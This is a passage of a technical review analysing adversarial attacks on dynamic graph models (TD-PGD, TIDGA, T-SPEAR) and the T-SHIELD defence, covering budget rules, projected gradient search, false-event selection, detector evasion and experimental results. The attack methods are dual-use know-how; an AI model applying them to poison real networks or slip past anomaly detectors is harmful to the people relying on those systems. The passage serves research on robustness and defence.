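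The guarantee is weaker for a single step. Suppose a busy month with 1,000 changes is followed by a quiet one with 20. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker may make 100 flips in the busy month and two in the quiet one. When the 100 flips revert, the quiet month can show up to 122 changes, about six times the natural number. A detector with one fixed threshold, set high enough to allow for busy months, would not flag this, but a detector that had learned what quiet months look like might.

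The published theorem is looser than the bound above. It reads

$$|1-2\varepsilon|\,\bar d \;\le\; \bar d' \;\le\; 2\varepsilon\,\bar d + \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is twice the average number of links per snapshot. The extra term arises because the proof replaces the distance between two consecutive snapshots with the sum of their sizes, as if they had no links in common. In a network with 1,000 links per snapshot and 200 changes per step, the published upper limit at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is 2,040 changes, against 240 from the direct derivation. Only the tighter bound supports the paper's conclusion that the attacker can keep the average rate of change near its original value by choosing $\varepsilon$.

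The published lower limit also fails when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5, because the absolute value starts to rise again. If a network alternates between two states, an attacker who may make half as many flips as there are natural changes can hold it at a midpoint in every snapshot, so that nothing changes. Yet at $\varepsilon = 0.9$, which allows even more flips, the formula gives a lower limit of 80% of the natural change. This matters for the experiments, which go up to $\varepsilon = 0.9$ and give exact figures for $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the rule allows the average rate of change to double or to fall to zero.

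Sharma and colleagues extend the argument from links to node embeddings, which some detectors monitor. They show that the edits can move the embeddings at step $t$ by at most $\lVert\nabla f\rVert\, t\,\varepsilon\,\bar d$, where $\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ measures how strongly the model's embeddings respond to small changes in the links. Models that are easy to attack tend to respond strongly, so the bound is loosest for them.

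### From fractional links to real ones

TD-PGD takes its search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), from work on static graphs. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) used it in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* to attack node classification under a single total budget. Because an edge is either flipped or not, ordinary gradient methods do not apply, so they let each decision take any value between 0 and 1 and converted the results to whole flips at the end. TD-PGD keeps this procedure but gives each snapshot its own budget, $\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon d_t$.

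A vector $s_t$ holds one value for each possible flip in snapshot $t$. A value of 0.3 gives an absent link a weight of 0.3 and lowers an existing link's weight from 1 to 0.7. The victim model can process fractional links, so the attacker can compute how the loss changes with each value. All values start at 1. In each of 50 rounds, the attack runs the model on the altered history and moves every value in the direction that increases the prediction loss.

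After such a step, some values usually lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and their sum may exceed the allowance. The projection replaces $s_t$ with the nearest vector that obeys the rule:

$$s_t \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(s_t - \mu_t\big)$$

Clipping raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. If the clipped values add up to at most $\varepsilon_t$, $\mu_t$ is zero. Otherwise the attack looks for the $\mu_t$ that makes them add up to exactly $\varepsilon_t$. Since a larger $\mu_t$ never increases the sum, the attack can find it quickly by bisection, which repeatedly tries the midpoint of an interval and keeps the half that must contain the answer.

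For example, suppose five possible flips have the values 1.6, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.3, and the snapshot's allowance is two flips. Clipping alone gives 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 2.8. Subtracting 0.3 before clipping gives 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, which add up to 2.

The last stage turns the values into whole flips by treating them as probabilities. In the example, every random draw includes the first flip, 60% of draws include the second and 40% include the third. The attack discards draws that break the limit, such as those containing all three, and runs the model on the others to find the most harmful one. To guarantee at least one valid solution, it also adds a candidate without a random draw, made up of the flips with the highest values, here the first and second.

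Greedy TGA selects one flip at a time and keeps it, while TD-PGD adjusts all the values together and can reverse earlier changes. TD-PGD also computes the same number of gradients however many flips are allowed, whereas greedy TGA needs more for each additional flip. On Reddit, the largest network tested, TD-PGD took about half as long per target as a version of TGA that Sharma and colleagues had adapted to the new rule.

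The method is not guaranteed to find the best flips. The projection is exact, but gradient descent reliably finds the optimum only for convex problems, and a neural network's loss is generally not convex. The gradients are also computed on a graph with fractional links, and the model may respond differently to the real graph. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that random rounding may not produce the best set of flips.

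### Attacking in real time

The standard version of TD-PGD edits the history after all the snapshots have arrived. Sharma and colleagues also built an online version for an attacker who must commit to edits as each snapshot arrives. The TDAP rule suits this attacker because the number of edits it allows depends only on the current snapshot and the one before. Under a total budget, the attacker would have to guess how many edits to save for later snapshots.

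The attacker cannot yet compute the loss at the final step, because it depends on snapshots that don't exist. Online TD-PGD uses the loss at the current step instead. At time $t$, it runs the model on the altered history so far and looks for edits that worsen the model's predictions for time $t$. The justification is that the final loss decomposes into one term per snapshot when the loss is cross-entropy and the model encodes snapshots in sequence. The published update rule covers all snapshots up to the present, although the problem statement forbids changes to earlier ones, so it is unclear whether the attack can revise earlier edits. An implementation that did so would have more power than a real-time attacker.

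TGA ranks flips by the final loss, so it could not be used in the online test, which compared TD-PGD with random flips and with flips at the best-connected nodes. TD-PGD did the most damage in most cases. For EvolveGCN on UCI, a message network, it caused a drop up to five times as large as the other methods did, close to the drop in the offline attack.

Being unable to see future snapshots weakened the attack more against some other models. The offline attack reduced GC-LSTM's AUC on UCI by around 30% at the highest allowances, while the online drops stayed below about 15%. TD-PGD also performed poorly against DySAT on Radoslaw and GC-LSTM on Reddit. Sharma and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that these models had learned complicated, non-convex functions, for which an edit that is harmful at one step may not be harmful at the last.

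### Three architectures on three networks

The main experiment used the Radoslaw emails, UCI messages between about 1,900 users, and hyperlinks between 35,000 Reddit communities. The UCI data has 13 two-week snapshots. The Reddit data has 20 snapshots, and the paper gives their interval as both four weeks and two months. Only two months would cover the full dataset, which spans more than three years. The interval affects the attack because a longer one usually contains more natural change, which allows more flips.

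Sharma and colleagues trained DySAT, GC-LSTM and EvolveGCN-O on clean data, then altered the models' input with full access to their parameters. They drew three sets of targets from the final snapshot, each with 100 true links and 100 absent ones. For each target, the attack could add or delete only links involving either endpoint. The set-up as described does not prevent the attacker from adding or deleting the target link itself in earlier snapshots. In an email network, past contact between two people is likely to be strong evidence of future contact, so this edit would be powerful.

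The table gives the results at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, with the standard deviation of the drop. The last column applies the drop to the clean AUC and is approximate, because the clean scores may come from a larger set of test links.

| Network | Model | Clean AUC | Relative drop | Implied AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radoslaw | DySAT | 0.74 | 47% ± 5 | 0.39 |
| Radoslaw | GC-LSTM | 0.81 | 53% ± 5 | 0.38 |
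| Radoslaw | EvolveGCN | 0.74 | 92% ± 4 | 0.06 |
| UCI | DySAT | 0.95 | 4% ± 2 | 0.91 |
| UCI | GC-LSTM | 0.97 | 16% ± 1 | 0.81 |
| UCI | EvolveGCN | 0.87 | 96% ± 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Reddit | DySAT | 0.95 | 23% ± 4 | 0.73 |
| Reddit | GC-LSTM | 0.94 | 16% ± 1 | 0.79 |
| Reddit | EvolveGCN | 0.94 | 79% ± 3 | 0.19 |

At higher allowances, EvolveGCN's drop approached 100%. TD-PGD did more damage than the three other methods (adapted TGA, random flips and flips at the best-connected nodes) for every model and network except GC-LSTM on Reddit, up to about four times as much. The adapted TGA was often second, but in many cases it did no better than random flips. However, Sharma and colleagues limited it to 300 seconds per target, which put it at a disadvantage on Reddit, where it reached that limit at larger allowances.

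EvolveGCN lost the most accuracy on all three networks, and differences in clean accuracy don't explain why. On Radoslaw it started level with DySAT and lost nearly twice as much. On Reddit all three models started within 0.01 of each other, but EvolveGCN's drop was more than three times DySAT's and about five times GC-LSTM's.

It is less clear whether DySAT or GC-LSTM is more robust. On Radoslaw, the gap between them is about as large as the standard deviation across target sets. On UCI, DySAT lost only 4% and GC-LSTM four times as much. On Reddit, GC-LSTM lost less than DySAT. Sharma and colleagues still describe DySAT as slightly more robust and suggest that attention makes a model less sensitive to altered inputs. They attribute GC-LSTM's resistance to its high complexity and EvolveGCN's weakness to its low complexity. These explanations are guesses, because the experiment compared whole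 models. A proper test would change one component at a time, for instance by replacing DySAT's attention with a plain average. DySAT's code also came from a different software library than the code for the other two models.

Budi and Amagasa later ran TD-PGD on the same three networks, as a poisoning attack with a total budget, in *Exploiting Temporal Importance for Adversarial Attacks on Dynamic Graphs*. EvolveGCN again lost far more performance than GC-LSTM. They attribute this to the way EvolveGCN's weights evolve, a claim the next section examines.

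But the weakness may not extend to other tasks. Sharma and colleagues also had the models identify the research fields of well-connected authors in a co-author network. At the highest allowances, GC-LSTM lost well over half its accuracy, EvolveGCN about 30% and DySAT about 5%. An attack on node features, which the same rule can limit, reduced all three models' accuracy on randomly chosen authors by around 30%.

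A small drop can also mean that the attack failed to find the harmful edits. TD-PGD depends on gradients, so if these poorly predict the effect of whole flips, the model will look more robust than it is. A stronger search under the same rule might therefore cause DySAT to lose more on UCI than the 4% it lost under TD-PGD.

The same $\varepsilon$ can also allow very different numbers of flips on different networks. For a single target, the number allowed appears to depend on how much the links of its two endpoints change, since Sharma and colleagues remark that targets with few links get few flips. Radoslaw has roughly 20 links per person in each snapshot, while UCI and Reddit have about two per node, so the larger drops for DySAT and GC-LSTM on Radoslaw may partly reflect more flips. Comparisons between models on the same network avoid this problem.

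TD-PGD's lead over TGA was much smaller in Jeon and colleagues' poisoning experiments, where it lowered performance by 22% on average, one percentage point more than TGA did. TD-PGD harmed DySAT more than TGA did on all five data sets, with an average drop of about 20% against 17%. TGA harmed JODIE, an event-stream model, slightly more than TD-PGD did on four of the five. The advantage that Sharma and colleagues measured may therefore depend on attacking a trained snapshot model, the setting they designed TD-PGD for.

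### Would a detector notice?

The TDAP rule is meant to avoid detection, so whether the attack does so needs its own evidence. For simple detectors that count changed links, Sharma and colleagues offer only an argument from their theorem, which covers the average change over the whole history, while such a detector checks each step. They did run tests modelled on two detectors that use node embeddings.

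The first detector comes from *DynGEM* (2018). Goyal, Kamra and colleagues trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) on each snapshot in turn, measured how far the embeddings moved between snapshots, and looked for spikes. In emails between Enron executives, the three main spikes fell in February 2001, June 2001 and January 2002. The first coincided with the appointment of a new chief executive, and the last with a resignation and the start of a criminal investigation.

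Sharma and colleagues measured the same kind of movement, but in the victim models' embeddings. For each combination of model, network and $\varepsilon$, they used a two-sample t-test to check whether the average movement in the clean and attacked histories differed by more than chance would readily produce. It did in 40 of 117 cases, at the usual threshold of $p \le 0.05$. The table shows the smallest allowance at which the test found a difference.

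| Network | DySAT | GC-LSTM | EvolveGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radoslaw | never | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| UCI | never | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reddit | never | 0.6 | 0.3 |

DySAT accounts for a third of the cases but none of the significant ones, so the test found a significant difference in about half the cases for the other two models. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it found a difference for EvolveGCN on all three networks and for GC-LSTM on two. The largest drops in AUC therefore came with measurable changes in the embeddings. The most worrying result is DySAT on Radoslaw, where the attack cut AUC by nearly half but the $p$-values never fell below 0.83.

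However, a high $p$-value doesn't prove that an attack is undetectable. A non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). A history of 12 snapshots contains only 11 transitions between snapshots, which is a small sample if the test treats each history separately.

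The t-test also compares averages, whereas a detector checks each step for unusual movement. Suppose the embeddings normally move by about 10 units per step, with a standard deviation of 2, and an attack raises one of 11 movements from 10 to 25. The average rises only to 11.4, and the spike also increases the variance, so the t-test gives a $p$-value of about 0.4. An alarm set at 20 would detect the attack immediately.

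Researchers would need an equivalence test to support a claim of stealth. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard procedure, in which the researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Here, that difference could be the smallest shift that a detector could exploit without too many false alarms. Running a detector and reporting how many attacks it catches at a fixed false-alarm rate would be a more direct test.

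Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence for DySAT beyond the $p$-values by comparing the range of the embedding movements, from smallest to largest, before and after the attack. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the range changed by 6% or less for the median DySAT target on each network. For EvolveGCN, the median change was between 11% and 25%, and the range changed by more than 120% for a tenth of its Reddit targets. This measure can also miss an attack, because the range stays the same if every movement grows by an equal amount.

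Both measures, as defined in the paper, add up movement across all nodes, while each attack edits the links of only two nodes. A few nodes that move a lot can have little effect on the total, particularly in a network of 35,000 nodes. A detector that tracked each node separately might find attacks that these tests missed.

The second detector, *NetWalk* (2018), learns embeddings from walks through the network, groups them into clusters and treats links far from every cluster as anomalies. Sharma and colleagues again used the victim models' embeddings, grouped them into five clusters and compared the distances before and after the attack on Radoslaw and UCI. They found a significant difference in only five cases. Four were for EvolveGCN on Radoslaw at allowances of 0.3 and above, and the fifth was for DySAT on Radoslaw at 0.9. At lower allowances, DySAT's smallest $p$-value was 0.053, just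 above the threshold. For EvolveGCN on UCI, where the attack did the most damage, the published results stop at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

Neither test used the detector's own embeddings, which may matter a great deal. Goyal and colleagues designed DynGEM to produce embeddings that change little when the graph changes little, and they consider this stability crucial for finding anomalies. In their Enron test, an older autoencoder method applied to each snapshot separately was about 15 times less stable by their measure. Victim models trained only to predict links may have equally unstable embeddings, which would make an attack harder to detect. The tests show how visible TD-PGD is to a defender who monitors the victim model's embeddings, but a separate detector could do better or worse.

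Sharma and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The first is memory, because TD-PGD stores a value for every flip it considers. An attack on a single target needs roughly one value per node in each snapshot, but an untargeted attack on Reddit that considered every pair of communities would need about 600 million values per snapshot. The attack is therefore practical mainly against chosen targets or on small networks.

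The second limit concerns detectors that examine how often particular nodes interact. *F-FADE* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2020) estimates how frequently each pair of nodes should interact, given the structure of the network, and scores every new interaction by how likely its observed frequency is. It can flag someone who suddenly starts contacting a different group. It can also flag a burst of messages to many members of one group, even if the number sent to each member is normal.

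The TDAP rule does not help the attack evade this kind of detector, because it limits how many links change, not which ones. Twenty false links among 200 natural changes satisfy the rule at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, even if all 20 connect people who would not normally write to each other. Deletions might be harder to catch, since F-FADE scores only interactions that occur. Sharma and colleagues expect that TD-PGD may fail against frequency-based detectors, but they did not test this.

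## Does an early change do more harm? TIDGA and weight-evolving models

TD-PGD limits the number of flips in each snapshot, but it isn't designed to favor early or late flips. Budi and Amagasa suspected that early flips do more damage. A snapshot model processes the history in order, so a change in the first snapshot can pass through many more recurrent updates before the prediction than a change in the last. In 2026 they used this idea in an attack called TIDGA (Temporal Importance-aware Dynamic Graph Attack). If they are right, defenders should check the oldest records most carefully.

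### How TIDGA favours early snapshots

TIDGA gives each snapshot $t$ in a sequence of $T$ a position weight:

$$\alpha(t) = \frac{T-t}{T}\, e^{-\lambda t}$$

The first factor is the fraction of the sequence still to come. Radoslaw has 13 snapshots, and the experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.1. The weight is then $\tfrac{12}{13}e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.84, for the first snapshot and $\tfrac{1}{13}e^{-1.2}$, or about 0.02, for the twelfth, which is the last one the attacker can change.

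Budi and Amagasa include the second factor to represent attenuation, the fading of an edit's influence as it passes through successive updates, but $e^{-\lambda t}$ is largest for the first snapshot, where an edit passes through the most updates and should fade the most. To represent attenuation, the factor should be $e^{-\lambda(T-t)}$. With that change, the first snapshot would have a weight of 0.28 and the twelfth 0.07, so the ratio between them would fall from 36 to four. With the corrected factor and $\lambda = 0.5$, the eleventh snapshot would have the highest weight. Whether early snapshots deserve priority therefore depends on how quickly influence fades in the trained model, which the formula does not measure.

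A second weight reflects how long links last. It averages the Jaccard similarity between a snapshot's links $E_t$ and those of the next $K$ snapshots, with $K = 3$ in the experiments:

$$\beta(t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|E_t \cap E_{t+k}|}{|E_t \cup E_{t+k}|}$$

Two snapshots with 100 links each, 60 of them shared, have a similarity of 60/140, or 0.43. Budi and Amagasa reason that a model learns persistent links more deeply, so disturbing a stable period should do more harm. But $\beta$ is a single number for the whole snapshot, so it doesn't direct the attack towards the persistent links within it.

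TIDGA multiplies the two weights and divides by their mean over all snapshots, which gives a multiplier $\tilde W(t)$ that averages 1. The search then proceeds much as in TD-PGD, but with one total budget and a different step size for each snapshot:

$$S_t \leftarrow S_t + \eta\, \tilde W(t)\, \nabla_{S_t}\mathcal L$$

Here $S_t$ holds the fractional flips for snapshot $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The multiplier changes how fast the values move, but it doesn't reserve any of the budget for early snapshots. With a multiplier of 2 for an early flip and 0.2 for a late one, both values rise at the same speed if the late flip's gradient is ten times as large. If that gradient is larger still, the late flip's value rises faster and the budget goes to the late flip.

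The experiments use Adam, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. If the code multiplied the gradients by the weights before this rescaling, the weights would largely cancel out. They have their intended effect only if the code applies them to the step itself, as their description as a learning-rate multiplier implies.

### A clear gain in one case out of six

Budi and Amagasa ran poisoning attacks on EvolveGCN-O and GC-LSTM with 5, 10, 20 or 50 changes and four random seeds. They used the same three networks as Sharma and colleagues. TIDGA did best against EvolveGCN-O on Radoslaw, where they also tested each weight separately. The table shows the results for 50 changes.

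| Attack | Relative drop in AUC |
|---|---|
| TIDGA, position weight only | 60.56% |
| TIDGA, both weights | 60.10% |
| TIDGA, persistence weight only | 54.45% |
| TD-PGD | about 54% |
| TGA | 19.29% |
| Random changes | 9.62% |

If the clean AUC was close to the 0.74 that Sharma and colleagues measured, TIDGA lowered it to about 0.30 and TD-PGD to about 0.34. Most of the damage therefore comes from the search method that the two attacks share. The position weight adds about six percentage points. The persistence weight adds almost nothing alone and slightly reduces the effect when the two are combined.

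TIDGA's lead over TD-PGD grew from 1.17 points at five changes to 6.10 at 50. The reported $p$-value of 0.0000305 is the smallest a two-sided Wilcoxon test can produce from 16 pairs. Four budgets and four seeds make 16 pairs, so TIDGA apparently did better in every pair. That is good evidence of a real difference on this network, but runs on one network can't show that it extends to others.

It mostly did not extend to the other five combinations:

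| Network | EvolveGCN-O | GC-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Radoslaw | TIDGA ahead by 1.17 to 6.10 points | TD-PGD ahead by 0.34 to 1.38 points |
| UCI | About equal | TD-PGD ahead |
| Reddit | TD-PGD ahead by 0.61 to 1.78 points | TD-PGD ahead, 6.48% against 3.23% at 50 changes |

On Radoslaw, TIDGA's 50 changes lowered GC-LSTM's AUC by only 15.79%, about a quarter of the drop for EvolveGCN-O. On UCI, both attacks did less damage to EvolveGCN-O with 20 changes than with 10 or 50. An attacker allowed 20 changes could make only the best 10, so the searches must have missed better solutions. Differences of a point or two between attacks may therefore reflect how well each search went, as well as the timing of the edits.

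The comparison has two further weaknesses. Budi and Amagasa describe their TD-PGD baseline as keeping its temporal constraints, while TIDGA has only a total budget. If so, the attacks differ in their constraints as well as their weights. They also did not test TIDGA with the weights reversed, to favour late snapshots, or shuffled at random. Such a test would show whether uneven step sizes help the search regardless of which snapshots they favour.

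### Where the changes landed

Budi and Amagasa also compared the share of changes that the weights assigned to each part of the history with the share that ended up there.

| Network | Early: intended | Early: actual | Late: intended | Late: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radoslaw | 65.4% | 49.2% | 7.3% | 22.5% |
| Reddit | 69.4% | 17.3% | 6.1% | 70.2% |

The position weight alone gives the intended shares to the last decimal if "early" means the first four of Radoslaw's 12 editable snapshots and the first six of Reddit's 19, and "late" means Radoslaw's last four and Reddit's last seven. Either the persistence weight hardly varied or the calculation did not include it.

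The Reddit result contradicts the hypothesis. An even spread would put 37% of the changes in the late snapshots, but 70.2% landed there even though TIDGA's weights strongly discouraged late changes. Snapshot 18 alone received 51%, although the position weight slowed its updates to about 6% of the average speed. The gradients evidently favoured late edits too strongly for the weights to reverse this. Budi and Amagasa accept this and conclude that the weighting becomes counterproductive when the gradients point to late snapshots.

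They also conclude that the gradients favoured early snapshots on Radoslaw, but the table doesn't establish this. The search that produced the actual shares was already weighted towards early snapshots, and the late ones still received three times their intended share. The placement of TD-PGD's unweighted changes would be better evidence. Gradients can also mislead, as earlier attacks showed, so a direct test would put all 50 changes in one snapshot at a time and measure the damage each time.

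### Can an early edit build up?

An edit's effect depends on how much each update amplifies or shrinks the disturbance, as well as on the number of updates. In a simple recurrence, each update multiplies the disturbance by some factor. Over 11 updates, a factor of 1.1 makes it almost three times as large, while a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to less than a third. Early edits do more harm than late ones only if the trained model amplifies disturbances, or at least preserves them while they spread to more nodes.

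Budi and Amagasa argue that EvolveGCN-O amplifies early edits because they alter the evolving weights, and the effect carries through every later weight update. They expect less accumulation in GC-LSTM because it keeps its parameters fixed. But their explanation uses the equation $W_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(H_{t-1}, W_{t-1})$, in which the node embeddings $H$ feed into the weights, while their experimental section gives the equation for EvolveGCN-O as $W_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(W_{t-1})$, with no embeddings.

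The second equation is correct, because Pareja and colleagues defined EvolveGCN-O without node embeddings in the weight updates. The proposed cascade therefore requires a model like EvolveGCN-H, which Budi and Amagasa did not attack.

Poisoning lets early edits affect the trained parameters. But EvolveGCN-O uses the same LSTM parameters at every time step, so late edits can change them too, and early edits gain no obvious advantage this way. GC-LSTM, by contrast, carries information from early snapshots forward. Judging by the equations alone, TIDGA should have been more likely to succeed against GC-LSTM than against EvolveGCN-O, but the opposite happened on Radoslaw.

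Theory gives some support to the idea that early changes do more harm, though in a different kind of model. Marisca, Bamberger and colleagues (2025), in *Over-squashing in Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, studied models that process time with stacked causal convolutions, which are filters that combine each time step with a few earlier ones. They proved that these models can be more sensitive to inputs from the distant past than to recent ones, and confirmed this in experiments.

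This happens because distant inputs can reach the output by more routes. If each filter covers the current step and the one before, a stack of ten layers has one route from the current step to the output, ten from the previous step and 45 from the step before that. However, Marisca and colleagues analysed changes to node features on a fixed graph, not edge flips, and neither EvolveGCN nor GC-LSTM uses temporal convolutions. They also describe modifications that reduce the imbalance, so processing a sequence does not inevitably cause it.

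An example from the TGA experiments suggests that timing sometimes matters little. Chen and colleagues traced how both versions of their attack hid one link in Radoslaw. The traversal search mostly edited the earlier snapshot and the greedy search mostly edited the more recent one, but they lowered the link's probability from 0.81 to similar levels, 0.19 and 0.16. Chen and colleagues suggest that early edits may be harder to notice because people pay more attention to recent events. An attacker might therefore choose early edits even if they do no extra damage. But the example covers only one link and two snapshots, and the victim model, DDNE, passes the hidden states from all snapshots directly to its decoder.

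### Why is EvolveGCN so easy to attack?

Whatever effect timing has, EvolveGCN-O lost far more accuracy than GC-LSTM in both sets of link prediction experiments. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the model's low complexity, while Budi and Amagasa attribute it to accumulation through the model's weights.

Accumulation cannot explain the results of Sharma and colleagues, who attacked a trained EvolveGCN-O. The model's sequence of weights was already fixed, but it still lost most of its AUC. The complexity explanation is compatible with those results, but it is vague because a simple model can also be insensitive to its input. It also fits poorly with their node classification test, in which GC-LSTM lost more accuracy than EvolveGCN on well-connected authors.

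The equations suggest a third possibility. EvolveGCN-O stores no history for individual nodes, a design Pareja and colleagues chose so that it could handle nodes that appear and disappear. If the scorer uses only the latest embeddings, a trained model therefore has no older node data to offset an attacker's changes to the latest snapshot. GC-LSTM and DySAT combine several snapshots, which could dilute the same changes. EvolveGCN-O's lack of node history would also explain why the online version of TD-PGD did almost as well as the offline version against EvolveGCN on UCI, since knowing the whole history in advance would help little. It doesn't explain why TIDGA's early weighting helped on Radoslaw, although retraining on poisoned data could account for some of that.

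The three explanations predict different results in tests that nobody has yet reported for these models:

| Test | Low complexity | Accumulation through weights | Reliance on the latest snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge EvolveGCN-O without changing its design | Smaller drop | Little change | Little change |
| Replace -O with -H | No large increase expected | Larger drop, especially from early edits | Little change if the latest snapshot still dominates |
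| Edit one snapshot of a trained model at a time | No particular pattern | Early edits do most harm | Only edits to the latest snapshot matter |
| Give each node a recurrent state, keeping model size fixed | Little change | Little change if the weights still evolve | Smaller drop |

Neither study can show which is right, because EvolveGCN and GC-LSTM differ in several ways at once: what the recurrence updates, whether nodes have their own state, and how many components the model has. A controlled experiment would start from one graph convolutional network and keep the features, scorer and training procedure the same throughout. Researchers would add evolving weights and node states, separately and together, at several matched model sizes, and attack every version with the same search and budget. They would need to run the attacks with and without retraining to separate damage to the learned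 parameters from damage to the input.

EvolveGCN-H would allow a more direct test of accumulation. Researchers could edit an early snapshot, record the drop in AUC, and then rerun the model on the edited history with the weights from the clean run. If the AUC recovered, the evolving weights must have carried the damage forward.

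## Poisoning streams of events: T-SPEAR, T-SHIELD and LoReTTA

Unlike TGA or TIDGA, an attack on an event stream must choose an exact time for every link it adds. *Spear and Shield* (Lee, Lee and Shin, 2023) presented a poisoning attack on event streams, T-SPEAR, and a defence, T-SHIELD. A later attack, LoReTTA, both adds and deletes events and works without a surrogate model.

### How T-SPEAR chooses false events

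T-SPEAR only adds events. The attacker sees all the data but knows neither the architecture nor the parameters of the victim model. To keep the false events inconspicuous, Lee and colleagues impose four constraints:

- The number of false events is at most a fraction $p$ of the number of real ones. With $p = 0.3$, the attacker can add about 47,000 events to the 157,000 in the Wikipedia data.
- The times of false events follow the distribution of real event times, so most of them fall in busy periods.
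- Both endpoints took part in at least one of the last $W$ real events, with $W$ set to 1,200. A long-dormant account cannot suddenly reappear.
- No node receives more than $N$ false events in a short stretch of the stream, which prevents sudden jumps in a node's activity.

The attacker trains a surrogate TGN on the clean data. For any two nodes $u$ and $v$ and any time $t$, its link classifier gives a score $\hat y_{uvt}$, the estimated probability of an event. T-SPEAR inserts events with very low scores, on the theory that they contradict the patterns the victim model needs to learn. In the simplest version, the attack draws a time $\tilde t$, scores every pair of recently active nodes and picks the least likely pair:

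$$(\tilde u, \tilde v) = \arg\min_{u,v \,\in\, V_{i,W}} \hat y_{uv\tilde t}$$

Here $V_{i,W}$ is the set of nodes in the last $W$ events before $\tilde t$.

Choosing events one at a time is slow, so the practical version works through the stream in batches of 600 real events. At $p = 0.3$ it needs 180 false events per batch. It scores all pairs of nodes from the previous batch, then solves an assignment problem with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs up nodes so that no node appears twice and the total score is as low as possible. Taking the 180 lowest scores would use the same few nodes repeatedly.

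Suppose editors A and B and pages X and Y were recently active, and the surrogate scores A–X at 0.01, A–Y at 0.02, B–X at 0.05 and B–Y at 0.30. The two lowest-scoring edges both involve A, so the attacker cannot insert both if each node may appear only once. It can insert either A–X and B–Y, whose scores total 0.31, or A–Y and B–X, whose scores total 0.07. T-SPEAR inserts the second pair because its total is lower.

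One round of matching may produce too few pairs. If the previous batch involved 200 editors but only 100 pages, a round yields at most 100 pairs. T-SPEAR then runs another round that excludes the pairs it already has, combines the results, keeps the 180 pairs with the lowest scores and randomly assigns the 180 times to them. Each page receives at most two false edits in that batch, but this limit applies to each batch separately. The Wikipedia data fill about 260 batches, so at this rate a page that is active throughout could receive around 500 false edits in a month.

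The constraints limit when false events happen and which nodes take part, but they don't require the pair to be plausible. T-SPEAR chooses to connect the nodes least likely to interact, which is the kind of event that F-FADE and similar detectors are designed to find. Lee and colleagues base their claim that the attack is stealthy on the constraints alone and report no test against a detector.

### Damage to four victim models

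The experiments cover Wikipedia edits, online courses (MOOC), messages at the University of California, Irvine (UCI) and trust ratings among Bitcoin traders. Lee and colleagues attacked TGN, JODIE, TGAT and DySAT and measured MRR against 100 random false links, the same measure that Jeon and colleagues later used for the High Impact Attack. The table averages the relative drops in MRR over the four data sets at $p = 0.3$.

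| Victim model | MRR on Wikipedia, clean → T-SPEAR | Average drop, random additions | Average drop, T-SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGN | 80.5% → 60.0% | 8% | 15% |
| JODIE | 63.2% → 33.8% | 25% | 29% |
| TGAT | 57.0% → 40.7% | 15% | 20% |
| DySAT | 66.6% → 62.0% | 10% | 11% |

DySAT, the only snapshot model, lost the least on average, although it lost 22% on MOOC. JODIE lost the most, but random additions caused most of its loss. Using the surrogate to choose events mattered most for TGN, which has the same architecture as the surrogate. It nearly doubled the damage to TGN but added only about one percentage point to DySAT's loss. The attack therefore transfers to other architectures mainly because any large number of false events harms them.

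The surrogate's size seems to matter little. T-SPEAR remained effective against TGN on Wikipedia and MOOC when the surrogate's embeddings ranged from half to four times the size of the victim's.

Across all 16 combinations of model and data set, T-SPEAR lowered MRR by an average of 18.9%, against 14.7% for random additions. The other four baselines connect nodes with few neighbours, low PageRank or little overlap between their neighbours. The best of them, which connects the two nodes with the lowest combined PageRank, lowered MRR by 16.4% without a surrogate. In five of the 16 combinations, three with JODIE and two with TGAT, one of the baselines did slightly more damage than T-SPEAR, although Lee and colleagues write that T-SPEAR consistently beats them.

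Lee and colleagues believe that T-SPEAR works especially well on TGN and JODIE because unlikely events distort their node memory, whereas TGAT and DySAT can use attention to give such events less weight. But on average TGAT lost more performance than TGN, which doesn't fit this explanation well. TGN may benefit from a second source of information, since it also attends over recent neighbours while JODIE relies on its memory alone, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell. Attacks that exploit node memory directly provide better evidence.

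The test also goes beyond ordinary poisoning because Lee and colleagues inserted false events into the validation and test periods as well as the training period. They computed the final scores only on real events, but the victim model still received false events as input while making the scored predictions. In a model with node memory, these events corrupt the stored state as well as the training.

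### T-SHIELD: a filter and a smoothness penalty

T-SHIELD filters the training data using the same criterion the attacker uses to choose events. On the assumption that low-scoring events do the damage, it scores every event with the victim model's own link classifier and discards those below a threshold $\tau$. The defender therefore doesn't need a separate detector.

The difficulty is that this classifier starts out untrained. A high threshold at that stage would discard many real events, while a low threshold later on would let false ones through. T-SHIELD therefore raises the threshold during training, from $\tau_s$ to $\tau_e$, on a cosine schedule. In its usual form, the threshold after a fraction $r$ of training is

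$$\tau(r) = \tau_s + \tfrac12(\tau_e - \tau_s)\big(1 - \cos \pi r\big).$$

On Wikipedia, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.9 during training. It would reach only 0.64 a quarter of the way through and 0.75 halfway through. By the end, the model learns only from events it gives a probability of at least 0.9.

Some false events will pass the filter, so T-SHIELD also discourages abrupt changes in a node's embedding. It adds a second term to the training loss:

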